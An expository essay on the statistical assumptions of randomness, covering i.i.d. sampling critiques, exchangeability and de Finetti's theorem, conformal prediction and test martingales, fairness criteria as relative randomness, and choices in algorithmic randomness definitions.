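Most data are not random samples. Researchers take whatever is available, such as the records of one prison, and apply formulas that assume random sampling. Berk and Freedman argue that this commits researchers to claims about how society works that are usually false. In one of their examples, a researcher wants to know what proportion of residents in a shelter for abused women would like a restraining order. The usual formula for the standard error (the estimated standard deviation of the proportion) assumes that women enter the shelter independently and with constant probabilities. But family violence gets worse around Christmas, and staff who have had trouble with one resident may be reluctant to admit similar women later.

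A researcher might answer that the residents are a random sample of all the people the same social processes could have produced. Berk and Freedman reply that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary". Nobody can study the population this researcher describes, and nobody has drawn a sample from it.

They also simulated a modest amount of dependence, in which a probation officer who has just cited one person for a violation cites the next with probability 0.5, and otherwise with probability 0.1. A researcher who sees 17 citations in 100 cases and assumes independence will report a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058 because the citations come in clusters. The 100 cases are only as informative as about 43 independent ones.

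A careful researcher might notice this dependence, since the correlation between successive cases is about 0.4. In a second simulation, one of the last four cases, chosen at random, influences the officer. The correct standard error is 0.062, but the correlation between successive cases is only about 0.12. Correlations of that size often occur by chance among 100 independent cases, so the researcher would probably miss the dependence.

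Mistakes like this could affect a discrimination case. Berk and Freedman imagine a district in which black people make up 34 per cent of the 1,084 people on probation but 45 per cent of the 119 people whom officers cite over six months. By the usual formula, the difference is 2.4 standard errors, which most researchers would call statistically significant. If the true standard error is 50 per cent larger, the difference is only 1.6 standard errors, and most researchers would no longer call it significant.

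The criticism applies most strongly to people who react to one another, and much less to coins or repeated measurements with a stable instrument. It has a long history. Vovk (2025), in *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction*, recounts that Jacob Bernoulli used the i.i.d. assumption to state his law of large numbers, and that Leibniz objected in letters to him that causes, and therefore probabilities, don't remain constant. Vovk thinks the assumption could still be a good starting point if people can reduce more realistic cases to it, but says he remains uncertain.

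### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

A sequence of observations is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so that 110, 101 and 011, for example, are equally probable. Every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable, because its probability is the product of the probabilities of its terms, which is the same in any order. Not every exchangeable sequence is i.i.d., and the tea cups are a counterexample. The conformal price ranges require only exchangeability, which makes every rank of the new error equally likely.

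Suppose a drawer contains two bent coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and another that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Somebody picks one at random and tosses it repeatedly. The probability of two heads is ½(0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.41, while heads-tails and tails-heads each have probability 0.09. The tosses are exchangeable, but they aren't independent for someone who doesn't know which coin it is. The first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, and if it does, the second lands heads with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82.

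The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s is a mixture of this kind. There is a probability distribution μ over the numbers p from 0 to 1 such that any string with k 1s and n − k 0s has probability

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p).

The probabilities are the same as if somebody drew a coin from a drawer of coins whose biases are distributed according to μ, and then tossed it forever. The device that tosses a fair coin once and copies the result corresponds to a drawer with one two-headed coin and one two-tailed coin. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to nearly every kind of observation that scientists use, with a distribution Q in place of p.

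The theorem can be explained by comparing the sequence to draws from an urn. If we know how many 1s there are in an exchangeable sequence of N terms, every arrangement of them is equally likely, so the first n terms are like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls. When N is much larger than n, drawing with replacement would make hardly any difference, and such draws are i.i.d. In an infinite sequence, N can be as large as we like, so the difference disappears.

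A short exchangeable sequence can differ greatly from a mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences. If an urn contains one black ball and one white ball, two draws without replacement never match. Two tosses of the same coin match with probability at least 1/2, whatever its bias, so choosing a coin at random and tossing it twice cannot reproduce the urn's distribution. With 500 balls of each colour, two draws match with probability 499/999, which is almost 1/2. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved that the error in approximating a fixed number of draws by such a mixture shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of balls in the urn.

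De Finetti held that probabilities are degrees of belief, and he denied that a coin has a true but unknown probability of heads. His theorem still lets people with this view use the standard calculations. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, presents it as a link between subjective and frequentist probability. If people judge that the order of the tosses is irrelevant, however long the sequence, they must calculate as if the tosses were i.i.d. with an unknown p. Learning from data is then the same as Bayesian updating about an unknown distribution, as *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (2025) notes. For example, if μ is uniform, so that all values of p are equally plausible, the probability of heads after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 7/12 after six heads in ten tosses.

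Freedman objects that the theorem only relates parts of a person's opinion to one another. People whose opinion is exchangeable must be certain that the frequency of heads will converge, but their opinion doesn't make it converge. In his example, 20 tosses alternate between tails and heads, starting with tails. Most people would expect tails next, but people who have assumed exchangeability must ignore the alternation and give tails the same probability as after any other 20 tosses with ten heads. Freedman is right that the theorem can't show whether the order of real tosses matters. A judgement of symmetry can replace belief in a true distribution when calculating probabilities, but people still need a reason to think the symmetry exists.

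### Where the two assumptions separate

For infinite sequences, any valid test of the i.i.d. assumption is also a valid test of exchangeability, and vice versa, so no test can reject one without rejecting the other. *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* (Vovk, 2026) derives this from de Finetti's theorem. To test a hypothesis at the 5 per cent level, a statistician chooses in advance a set of records that has probability at most 5 per cent under every distribution the hypothesis allows, and rejects the hypothesis if the actual record is in the set. Suppose the set has probability at most 5 per cent under every i.i.d. distribution. Its probability under an exchangeable distribution is an average of its probabilities under i.i.d. distributions, so it is also at most 5 per cent.

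Real records are finite, and for a fixed number of observations N the assumptions can be very different. Vovk's example is the event that the observations are the numbers from 1 to N in some order, with no repeats. If somebody shuffles N numbered cards and turns them over, every order is equally likely, so the record is exchangeable and the event has probability 1. If the observations are i.i.d. and each number i has probability qᵢ, the event has probability

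N! × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_N.

The qᵢ add up to at most 1, so their product is largest when each is 1/N. The probability is therefore at most N!/Nᴺ. For N = 7, this is 5,040/823,543, or about 0.6 per cent.

Someone who sees the numbers from 1 to 7 in a jumbled order can reject the i.i.d. assumption at the 1 per cent level without having any evidence against exchangeability. Under any i.i.d. model, the probability of seeing each number from 1 to N exactly once in N draws is at most about √(2πN) × e⁻ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. With 18 numbers, the evidence against i.i.d. would meet the five-sigma standard that physicists use to announce a new particle. Vovk proves that no event separates the two assumptions more than this one.

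The gap is smaller when there are only two possible values. Under the i.i.d. assumption, 1,000 tosses produce exactly 500 heads with probability at most 2.52 per cent, whatever the coin's bias, while exchangeability allows this outcome to be certain. In Berk and Freedman's experiment, the list of who got the treatment always has exactly 500 names, so a test that rejects i.i.d. on this outcome would always reject it at the 5 per cent level, even though the lottery was fair.

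The seven cards are exchangeable only because the sequence stops. If an eighth observation followed and always came from the numbers 1 to 7, it would repeat one of the first seven. Exchangeability would then require repeats to occur sometimes among the first seven as well, but those cards are all different. When the data remain exchangeable however long the sequence gets, de Finetti's theorem applies, and they can be treated as independent draws from a single unknown distribution.

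### What conformal prediction loses

Conformal prediction relies only on exchangeability, so it might waste information when the data are i.i.d. For each possible value of the next observation, the full version of the method ranks all N observations, including that value, from strangest (rank 1) to least strange. The value's rank divided by N is its p-value, and the prediction set contains every value whose p-value exceeds the chosen error rate. No p-value can be less than 1/N, so if the error rate is below 1/N, the set contains every possible value.

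Suppose the first six of seven observations are different numbers between 1 and 7. If the data are i.i.d., a predictor can exclude the missing number. A policy of excluding it will be wrong at most 0.6 per cent of the time, because it errs only when all seven numbers are different, which is Vovk's event. But if the observations come from shuffling seven cards numbered 1 to 7, the missing number is certain to come next. A predictor that has to work for all exchangeable data therefore can't exclude it, and conformal prediction can't exclude any number unless the user accepts an error rate of at least 1/7.

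Vovk argues that this weakness is "to a large degree apparent" rather than real. In the example, i.i.d. observations begin with six different numbers between 1 and 7 at most 4.3 per cent of the time, so the bolder predictor rarely excludes anything. More generally, one can turn any predictor that is valid for i.i.d. data into a conformal predictor that gives similar prediction sets, except on data that are strong evidence against the i.i.d. assumption.

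Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman proved the first version of this result with the algorithmic theory of randomness, from which conformal prediction also grew. In *Machine-Learning Applications of Algorithmic Randomness*, Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders describe an ideal predictor that adds each possible label to the data in turn and uses a universal test for i.i.d. data to measure how random each completed sequence is. No program can calculate this measure exactly, so they used a computable approximation and tried it on handwritten 2s and 7s.

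### Testing a stream of data

A program can also use ranks to test exchangeability as data arrive. It scores how strange each observation so far looks and turns the rank of the newest observation's score into a p-value, using a random number to break ties. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the data aren't exchangeable. Before each observation, the gambler chooses a nonnegative function f whose average over the interval [0, 1] is 1. When the p-value p arrives, the capital is multiplied by f(p). For example, f(p) = 2(1 − p) is a bet on small p-values. It multiplies the capital by 1.8 if p is 0.1 and by 0.2 if p is 0.9. The gambler's capital is called a conformal test martingale. By Ville's inequality, if the data are exchangeable, the probability that the capital ever reaches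 c is at most 1/c.

The gambler can't just bet on the data, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) points out. For coin tosses, the odds would have to be fair whatever the coin's bias p. If a capital of m becomes a after tails and b after heads, fairness requires

(1 − p)a + pb = m

for every p. This is possible only if a and b both equal m, so the gambler can never win or lose anything. The p-values avoid this problem because they are uniform for every distribution Q.

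Vovk ran such a test on 9,298 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. An image's score was its distance from the nearest image of the same digit divided by its distance from the nearest image of a different digit. The capital grew from 1 to 4.71 × 10¹⁸. With exchangeable data, the probability of it ever reaching that value is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. When Vovk put the same images in a random order, the capital fell to 0.0142, so the evidence against exchangeability came from the order of the images. Vovk judges that someone using a digit classifier on this stream would have wanted to retrain it after about 2,400 images.

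The first result shows that the images were not exchangeable in their original order, and so not i.i.d. It doesn't show whether the cause was the handwriting, the scanning or the way somebody compiled the file. It also doesn't show how much worse any particular classifier would do on the later images.

Low capital is much weaker evidence. The seven shuffled cards would usually produce low capital, although they aren't i.i.d. The test can also miss changes in data that aren't exchangeable. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* that, for independent observations and a fixed score, no conformal test martingale can detect a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same. For example, if the score is the size of a measurement error regardless of sign, the test won't detect that an instrument has switched from reading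 two degrees too high to two degrees too low. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that existing methods of detecting changes with these martingales are not optimal, so a gambler using one of them may fail to profit from a change that a better method would find.

According to Freedman (2009), in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, no test of independence can detect dependence in general at a higher rate than it raises false alarms. *Diagnostics Cannot Have Much Power Against General Alternatives* (2009) extends this result to tests for distinguishing i.i.d. observations from independent ones with different distributions.

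A machine could store a million records, each of 100 tosses of a fair coin, and play one back at random. The first 40 tosses almost always determine the other 60, so the tosses are far from independent. But a test that rejects 5 per cent of genuine records will also reject about 5 per cent of the stored ones, so applying it to one playback does little to distinguish the machine from a real coin. To discover that the records are stored, someone would have to open the machine, or collect well over a thousand playbacks and look for a repeat.

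## The argument for choosing a randomness assumption to fit the problem

Since no test can confirm that data are i.i.d., it makes sense to ask how much independence a given problem needs. A vet deciding whether to vaccinate only the female penguins in a colony needs to know whether flu is equally common in both sexes, but not whether penguins catch it from one another. Derr and Williamson (2025) argue in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning* that modellers should choose, for each problem, what the data must be independent of. They take this view from von Mises and support it with a comparison between randomness and fairness.

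### The premises

Statisticians use randomness as part of a model, a mathematical description of how the data arise, from which they derive predictions and error bounds. According to this argument, randomness is an assumption people make about data for a purpose, and they can judge it by how well it serves that purpose.

The next premise is Kamke's result that only sequences that are constant from some point on are independent of every other sequence. Any usable assumption of randomness must therefore ignore some dependence.

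Church and his successors used computability to decide what to leave out. Derr and Williamson think they chose it because it seemed more basic than randomness and so looked like a neutral limit. But a sequence can be typical, incompressible, unpredictable or independent only with respect to some tests, decoders, predictors or other sequences, and Derr and Williamson see no reason to accept only the computable ones. They conclude that the problem should determine what to leave out, and that the modeller should state that choice before seeing the data.

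The premises support this as advice to modellers, but they don't show that a universal definition is impossible. Someone could accept Martin-Löf's definition of "random" and still assume much less when pricing insurance. A weaker assumption is more likely to be true but justifies fewer conclusions. Derr and Williamson write that a fixed notion of randomness restricts the modeller "without reason or gain", then concede in a footnote that this is not entirely true. The i.i.d. assumption and some computability definitions guarantee that frequencies converge, which keeps estimation errors low in the long run. This is a large concession, because error bounds are the main reason people assume i.i.d. data.

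### Independence between sequences

In Kolmogorov's theory, events A and B are independent if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). Let A be the event that a die shows 1 or 2, and B the event that it shows 2 or 3. For a fair die, P(A) and P(B) are both 1/3, and their product is 1/9. Both events happen only if the die shows 2, which has probability 1/6, so A and B are not independent. Now suppose the die is loaded so that 1, 2 and 3 each have probability 1/4, and 4, 5 and 6 each have probability 1/12. Then P(A) and P(B) are both 1/2, P(A and B) is 1/4, and the events are independent.

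Derr and Williamson use a similar example to argue that independence has no definite meaning in the world until someone has said what the probabilities mean. They adopt von Mises's answer, that probabilities are limiting frequencies. Let x and y be sequences of 0s and 1s, and let p be the limiting frequency of 1s in x. Then x is independent of y if

(number of places up to n where x and y are both 1)/(number of places up to n where y is 1) → p.

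The sequence y works as a selection rule that keeps the places where it has a 1. If y has a limiting frequency q greater than zero, this condition holds exactly when a fraction pq of all places have a 1 in both sequences, which is Kolmogorov's product rule for frequencies.

These rules are simpler than von Mises's because they fix the places without using earlier outcomes. This restriction does no harm when the rules pick out groups of people, since nobody's sex depends on the predictions that other people received. But it excludes the rule "keep an even place if the term before it is 1", which von Mises needed to derive the probability of two heads in a row.

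### Horizontal and vertical randomness

Derr and Williamson use a penguin colony to contrast this kind of randomness with the i.i.d. assumption. They number the penguins and use one sequence, f, to record which have flu and another, s, to record which are female. Flu is random relative to sex if the frequency of flu among the females is the same as in the whole colony. They call this horizontal randomness because it compares one attribute's sequence with another's.

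In the i.i.d. model, each penguin has its own random variable, F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on, which is 1 if that penguin has flu. This is vertical randomness, which concerns the relation between penguins rather than the relation between flu and sex. Derr and Williamson also count exchangeability as vertical, but they count the algorithmic definitions as horizontal.

Neither kind of randomness implies the other. Suppose each penguin is equally likely to be male or female, females catch flu with probability 0.3 and males with probability 0.1, and no penguin affects any other. Every penguin then has flu with probability 0.2, independently of the rest, so F₁, F₂, F₃, … are i.i.d. But flu is not random relative to sex, because it is three times as common in females as in males.

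Suppose instead that the penguins live in pairs, one male and one female. Each pair catches flu with probability 0.2, and partners always catch it together. Flu is now random relative to sex, since the frequency is 20 per cent in males and in females, but the penguins are not independent. A vet who examines 50 pairs and treats the 100 penguins as independent will report a standard error of 4 percentage points, when the correct figure is about 5.7. This mistake wouldn't affect the decision whether to vaccinate only females, but it would matter to someone estimating how much vaccine to order.

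### Why the rules must come first

Von Mises insisted on choosing the selection rules before looking at the outcomes, and Derr and Williamson agree. Suppose a bank's software predicts that 300 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. A manager who wants to defend the software can pick 30 of those 300 and 70 of the others, so that the rate of positive predictions in the group is 30 per cent, the same as overall. A critic can pick 100 applicants who weren't predicted to repay, so that the rate is zero. Both can do this whatever the software did, so neither group is evidence for or against it.

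Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make this point about the critic in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. They compare complaining about such a group to overfitting, which is fitting a model to the accidents of one data set.

The choice of groups should not depend on the outcomes, and making it in advance is only a safeguard. An auditor who arrives a year later and uses the census categories, without having seen the predictions, has still chosen the groups fairly. A strict rule against later additions would also protect the lottery director whose son kept winning, if nobody had listed that pattern beforehand. Kolmogorov avoided this problem by allowing any pattern with a short description.

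### Three criteria of fairness

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often express it as statistical independence. Derr and Williamson consider three criteria, which they write with capital letters to distinguish them from the mathematical terms:

- Independence requires predictions to be independent of group membership. The same share of each group gets a positive prediction. Other names for this criterion are statistical parity and demographic parity.
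- Separation requires predictions to be independent of group membership among people with the same true outcome. Applicants who would repay have the same chance of a positive prediction in every group, and so do applicants who would default.
- Sufficiency requires true outcomes to be independent of group membership among people with the same prediction. Applicants with positive predictions repay at the same rate in every group, and so do applicants with negative ones.

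Suppose 100 applicants come from the north of a city and 100 from the south, and 60 of the northerners and 30 of the southerners would repay. A perfect predictor gives positive predictions to exactly those 90 people. It satisfies Separation and Sufficiency, because it treats all repayers alike and all its positive predictions are right. But it violates Independence, because 60 per cent of northerners get a positive prediction and only 30 per cent of southerners do.

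Now suppose the bank ignores the applications and approves exactly half of the repayers and half of the defaulters on each side, as a lottery would on average. This satisfies Independence and Separation. It violates Sufficiency, because 30 of the 50 approved northerners repay but only 15 of the 50 approved southerners do.

No predictor can satisfy both Independence and Sufficiency here. If northerners and southerners had the same share of positive predictions, and people with the same prediction repaid at the same rate in both groups, then the two groups would repay at the same rate overall, but they don't. The bank therefore has to choose a criterion as well as a list of groups.

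### Fair predictions as random predictions

A group can also be written as a sequence of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for each member. Derr and Williamson call a sequence of predictions fair to a set of groups if it is independent of each group's sequence. If the predictions have a limiting frequency, they are fair to those groups exactly when they are random relative to them, with each group serving as a selection rule.

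The other two criteria fit the same definition if we change the sequence. For Separation, we select the predictions for people who would repay and check whether that sequence is random relative to the groups, then do the same for people who would default. For Sufficiency, we select the true outcomes of people who got the same prediction.

The result follows directly from the definitions, but it lets results about randomness carry over to fairness. Derr and Williamson apply Kamke's argument to "perfectly fair" data, which they interpret as data independent of every possible group. In a finite population, if one applicant succeeds and another fails, the predictions are unfair to the group of people who failed. A bank could therefore be perfectly fair only by approving everybody or nobody. Derr and Williamson conclude that perfectly fair data either don't exist or are useless for statistics.

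This is correct for fairness to every possible group, but few people want that. Someone who calls a hospital's records perfectly fair probably means that they show no difference by sex, age or ethnicity, or by any combination of these. Data that vary from patient to patient can satisfy that finite list. The argument does show that "fair data" is an incomplete description until somebody lists the groups.

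### Groups that overlap

The list must include overlaps between groups if they matter. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people get a positive prediction, including 120 of the 400 people in group A and 150 of the 500 women. The rate is 30 per cent overall, in A and among women, so the predictions are random relative to both groups. But only 30 of the 200 women in A get a positive prediction. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

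| Group | People | Positive predictions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in A | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Men in A | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Women outside A | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| Men outside A | 300 | 60 | 20% |

Men in A are three times as likely as women in A to get a positive prediction. Outside A, women are twice as likely as men to get one, and the differences cancel in the totals. Both differences are too large to be due to chance in a fair lottery. If a lottery had picked the 300 people, the expected number of women in A would have been 60, with a standard deviation of about 5.8. The actual number was 30, more than five standard deviations below that.

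Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. In their example, a classifier gives positive predictions only to black men and white women. If race and sex are evenly and independently distributed, half of each race and half of each sex get a positive prediction, but no black women or white men do. Such a result can arise without anyone intending it. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when applying standard methods to real data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods often satisfy the constraints for single groups while substantially violating them for overlaps between those groups.

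Von Mises's theory has the same feature, and here the list of rules contains "women" and "A" but not "women in A". Adding this overlap to the list is enough to repair the example, because if its rate were also 30 per cent, subtraction would give 30 per cent in the other three rows. Conversely, as *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) points out, equal rates in all the overlaps guarantee equal rates in the larger groups, because each larger group's rate is an average of the rates in its parts.

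One solution is to list every combination of attributes. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe in *Classification* that several attributes can always be merged into one, such as a single attribute with the four values in the table. But the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no attribute. Ten such attributes make 1,024 combinations, so a population of 1,000 has fewer than one person in each on average, and a rate calculated from one person is almost meaningless. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) describes this as losing the statistical power that was an attraction of using groups.

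Kearns and colleagues deal with small groups by multiplying the difference in rates by the group's share of the population. Women in A score 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Ten people who all get negative predictions score 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003, although they do worse. This weighting makes the measure reliable, because ten people are too few to estimate a rate accurately, but it also lets a system treat a small minority very badly. Setting the permitted score is therefore another choice about whom to protect.

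### Would a default class be safer?

Modellers who can choose their own tests may choose ones they expect to pass. A bank that knows its software disadvantages women in A can choose to check women and A separately, but not women in A. Announcing the groups in advance doesn't prevent this, because the bank also controls the predictions. With a universal class of tests, the bank couldn't choose which tests to use.

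The computable rules are a poor choice for that class when the population is finite. A program can contain any list of 1,000 names, so every group of applicants is computable. Fairness to all computable groups would then mean fairness to all groups, which only constant predictions achieve. Derr and Williamson object that nobody knows what computable groups mean ethically, or whether the groups defined by gender are computable. Groups defined by gender are computable in any actual population, but so is every other group, so computability can't help decide whom to protect.

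A workable default has to be much smaller, and Kolmogorov's finite theorem from 1963 gives a rough idea of how small. For groups of at least 200 people and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, it guarantees that suitable predictions exist for any 18 groups. With a tolerance of 5 points, it guarantees this for only one group. Suitable predictions also exist for many longer lists of groups, as they did for the four rows of the table, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this in advance.

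Kearns and colleagues propose a compromise: choosing a large but structured class of groups. In one experiment, they used census and crime data with 18 protected attributes and considered every group that a weighted score of those attributes can define. Their method trained classifiers that made useful predictions and had approximately equal false positive rates across all these groups. Finding an unfairly treated group in such a class can be computationally hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often succeed. Multicalibration is a similar requirement for forecasts.

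This compromise still involves a choice, but it is much harder to abuse than a list of two groups. A regulator, rather than the bank, could also set the class for all banks, which would make it a default for lending but not a definition of randomness. The danger of convenient choices is therefore a good reason to take the choice away from the interested party, but a weaker reason to use the same class in every science.

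### A correction about Martin-Löf randomness

Derr and Williamson write, in their discussion of universal definitions, that accepting Martin-Löf randomness means fixing the set of selection rules to the computable ones. This is a slip, though they state the relation correctly in an appendix. Martin-Löf randomness is stronger than invariance under the computable rules, since one of Ville's sequences can have that invariance and still fail a Martin-Löf test.

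If a firm's hiring record were such a sequence, with a 1 for each man and a 0 for each woman, the share of men would tend to one half, both overall and in every infinite group of recruits that a computable rule selects. Yet at no point would the firm have hired more women than men.

The slip doesn't damage the main argument, since a Martin-Löf random sequence would still be fair to all computable groups. But it means that fairness is equivalent to randomness only as von Mises and Church defined it, by frequencies in selected places, and not under definitions that also exclude Ville's sequences.

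### The choices behind i.i.d. data

Derr and Williamson describe the i.i.d. assumption as "absolute and universal", because it makes the same demand in every problem and doesn't name any attribute or selection rule. Their argument about the die counts against this description, because if events are independent only relative to an assignment of probabilities, then so are observations, such as the tosses of the bent coin from the drawer.

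The modeller also chooses what counts as one observation. In the colony where partners always catch flu together, the pairs are independent even though the individual penguins are not. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that representing a population by a fixed probability distribution is already a substantial step, since people influence one another and populations change. The usual setup also assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes, which fails if a school gives extra help to a pupil it predicts will drop out.

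So the i.i.d. assumption is relative too, but its reference points are left unstated. This supports the case for relative randomness but weakens the contrast between horizontal and vertical. The remaining difference is in the questions each kind is used to answer, and an auditor often needs both. The 15 per cent rate among women in A describes 200 people. To conclude that the software would also disadvantage the next 200, the auditor needs some assumption about how applicants arrive. If they are i.i.d. and the true rate is 30 per cent, the standard deviation for 200 people is about 3.2 percentage points, so a shortfall of 15 points is very strong evidence against that rate. Limiting frequencies alone don't justify this step, so Derr and Williamson also assume that frequencies in a long enough record are close to their limits, an assumption they call crucial and debatable.

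### Demands on predictions and facts about data

Data could disprove von Mises's assumption that a sequence was random relative to some rules, and he would then have had to give it up. If a bank's predictions violate Independence, a regulator who believes in the criterion keeps it and tells the bank to change the predictions. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) note in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that models trained for accuracy rarely satisfy Independence by coincidence, so people who want it have to enforce it and need moral reasons for doing so.

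Derr and Williamson recognise this difference. They say it is often unreasonable to assume that data are already fair, and that people instead demand fairness of the predictions. They describe methods that enforce fairness as "randomization techniques", which is true only in the relative sense. A bank can give positive predictions to the 45 highest-scoring applicants on each side of the city, without any lottery, and the predictions will be random relative to the side a person lives on.

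Enforcing Independence usually makes predictions less accurate, because an accurate predictor uses every available dependence, including any on group membership. In the city example, even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would now reject 15 northerners who would have repaid and approve 15 southerners who would default. No other shared approval rate gives fewer than these 30 errors in 200 cases. But Separation and Sufficiency don't require this loss of accuracy, since the perfect predictor satisfies both without any errors. Enforcing Independence also doesn't change the data, so northerners would still repay at twice the rate of southerners.

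Derr and Williamson infer from their equivalence between randomness and fairness that randomness is an ethical choice and fairness is a modelling assumption. The inference about randomness goes too far if it extends beyond decisions about people. The same formula can express a fact in one place and a requirement in another, just as "50 kilometres an hour" can be a car's speed or a speed limit. A physicist who assumes that uranium atoms decay independently is not making an ethical choice. An insurer who decides that claims need to be equally frequent among men and women, but not among rich and poor, may well be making one.

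Their claim that fairness involves modelling assumptions is better supported. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), Independence is suitable when biased measurement has made the recorded outcomes untrustworthy. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) recommends the equivalent of Separation when records of the true outcomes are available. Suppose police records list arrests, and officers patrol some districts much more heavily than others. Whether Separation is sensible then depends on whether arrests measure crime well enough, which is a question of fact.

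Derr and Williamson also use the equivalence to argue against universal definitions of randomness. If there were one true randomness, they say, there would be one true fairness, yet people have argued about fairness for centuries without finding it. But someone can accept Martin-Löf's definition of a random sequence and still think that a bank should be fair only to certain groups. The long disagreement about fairness is a reason not to use a universal definition of randomness as a standard of justice, but not a reason for mathematicians to abandon it.

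### What independence leaves out

Predictions can satisfy Independence and still be plainly unfair. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an employer who deliberately hires unqualified members of a group so that their failure will seem to justify discrimination later. An employer can also do harm through ignorance, for example by recruiting economists from a group whose most talented members study something else. In both cases, the group can get exactly its share of the jobs.

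Carelessness can have a similar effect. *Machine learning fairness notions* gives the example of an employer who selects men carefully and women at random. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and half of each group is qualified. The employer hires 20 qualified men and picks 20 women at random, about ten of whom are qualified. Independence holds, because 20 per cent of each sex gets a job. Separation fails, because 40 per cent of the qualified men get a job but only about 20 per cent of the qualified women do. Sufficiency also fails, because all the men hired are qualified but only about half of the women hired are.

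The other criteria therefore detect some of what Independence misses, but all three compare only groups, predictions and outcomes. None covers whether applicants can appeal, whether the employer had a right to the information it used, or whether a prediction is an acceptable basis for the decision. Derr and Williamson accept that fairness is much more than statistical independence, and say that their equivalence holds only because these criteria define fairness so narrowly.

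## The choices left in the algorithmic definition

Martin-Löf's definition leaves several choices open, although Derr and Williamson object that a universal definition of randomness leaves the modeller nothing to choose. Before applying Martin-Löf's definition, someone has to fix a probability measure and decide what information the tests may use and which kind of test counts. For finite strings, they also have to pick a universal machine. Defenders of the definition have an answer for each choice, but some of the answers are much better than others.

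### The universal machine

By the invariance theorem, replacing one universal machine with another changes the complexity of a string by at most a constant. For short strings, that constant can determine whether the string counts as random. Let U be a universal machine and x any record of 1,000 coin tosses. We can build a machine, V, that checks the first digit of its program. If the digit is 1, V prints x, and if it is 0, V runs the rest of the program on U. V is also universal, and its shortest program for any string is at most one digit longer than U's, but its shortest program for x is a single digit. Anyone who chooses the machine after seeing a record can therefore make that record look as far from random as possible.

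The choice of machine can just as easily hide a pattern. Suppose a machine W prints p when its program is 1p, and runs p on U when its program is 1,000 zeros followed by p. On W, the shortest program for any string of fewer than 1,000 digits is one digit longer than the string, so 900 heads in a row are no more compressible than the results of 900 fair tosses.

Levin gives a simple reason why nobody can remove this dependence entirely. A program can swap any two strings and leave all the others unchanged, so if no computable relabelling of strings could change their complexity, all strings would have the same complexity. Complexity can therefore be invariant only approximately.

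Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to single out a natural machine using the idea that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to imitate. Suppose a universal computer reads random digits until it starts to imitate a second computer, which reads more random digits until it imitates a third, and so on. If the share of time spent on each computer settled to a stable value, those shares would give the computers weights that nobody had chosen. Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists on the set of all computers, and thinks the reason for the failure suggests that every other attempt must fail too. Restricting the process to a smaller set of computers can help, but then somebody has to choose the set.

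The choice of machine can also matter for long strings when computing time is limited. Here, a string counts as random if its shortest program is at least as long as the string. With some universal machines, a polynomial-time program that can look up whether any given string is random could solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. In *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, Milovanov (2026) constructed a universal machine for which no polynomial-time program can do this, even with this lookup.

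Milovanov's machine resembles W. Programs that begin with a fixed number of zeros imitate a standard machine, which leaves the programs beginning with 1 free. If a fast program could solve the halting problem using these answers, it could also count exactly how many strings have complexity at most m, for every m. Milovanov uses the free programs to give short descriptions to selected strings, so that every fast program gets this count wrong for some m.

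Without the time limit, the difference disappears. According to Milovanov, Kummer proved that for every universal machine, an algorithm can turn any program into a list of strings, at least one of which is random exactly when the program stops. One can therefore always use the set of random strings to solve the halting problem, and the choice of machine affects only how quickly.

The defender's answer is complete for infinite sequences. The Levin-Schnorr condition, K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ n − c, allows any constant c, so changing the machine can change c but not whether a sequence counts as random. The answer is also good enough for long finite records, provided that people choose an ordinary machine before they see the data, because a few thousand bits of translation matter little in a record of a million tosses. It doesn't help with a record of 20 tosses, which is much shorter than the translation.

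### The measure

A string of 1,000 digits with 700 ones and no other regularity takes about 886 bits to describe. The string is far from simple, but it belongs to a small set that is simple to describe, as *Higher Randomness* explains with a similar example. Like the earlier record with 900 heads, it is far from random for a fair coin, with a deficiency of about 114 bits, but typical of a biased coin, here one that lands heads 70 per cent of the time.

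The same holds for infinite sequences. *Irreversibility and randomness* gives a general criterion, due to Levin and Péter Gács. If P is a measure that a program can compute, a sequence is random relative to P exactly when there is a constant c such that, for every n,

K(x₁…xₙ) ≥ −log₂ P(x₁…xₙ) − c.

The formula is the same for every P, but nobody can use it without supplying a P.

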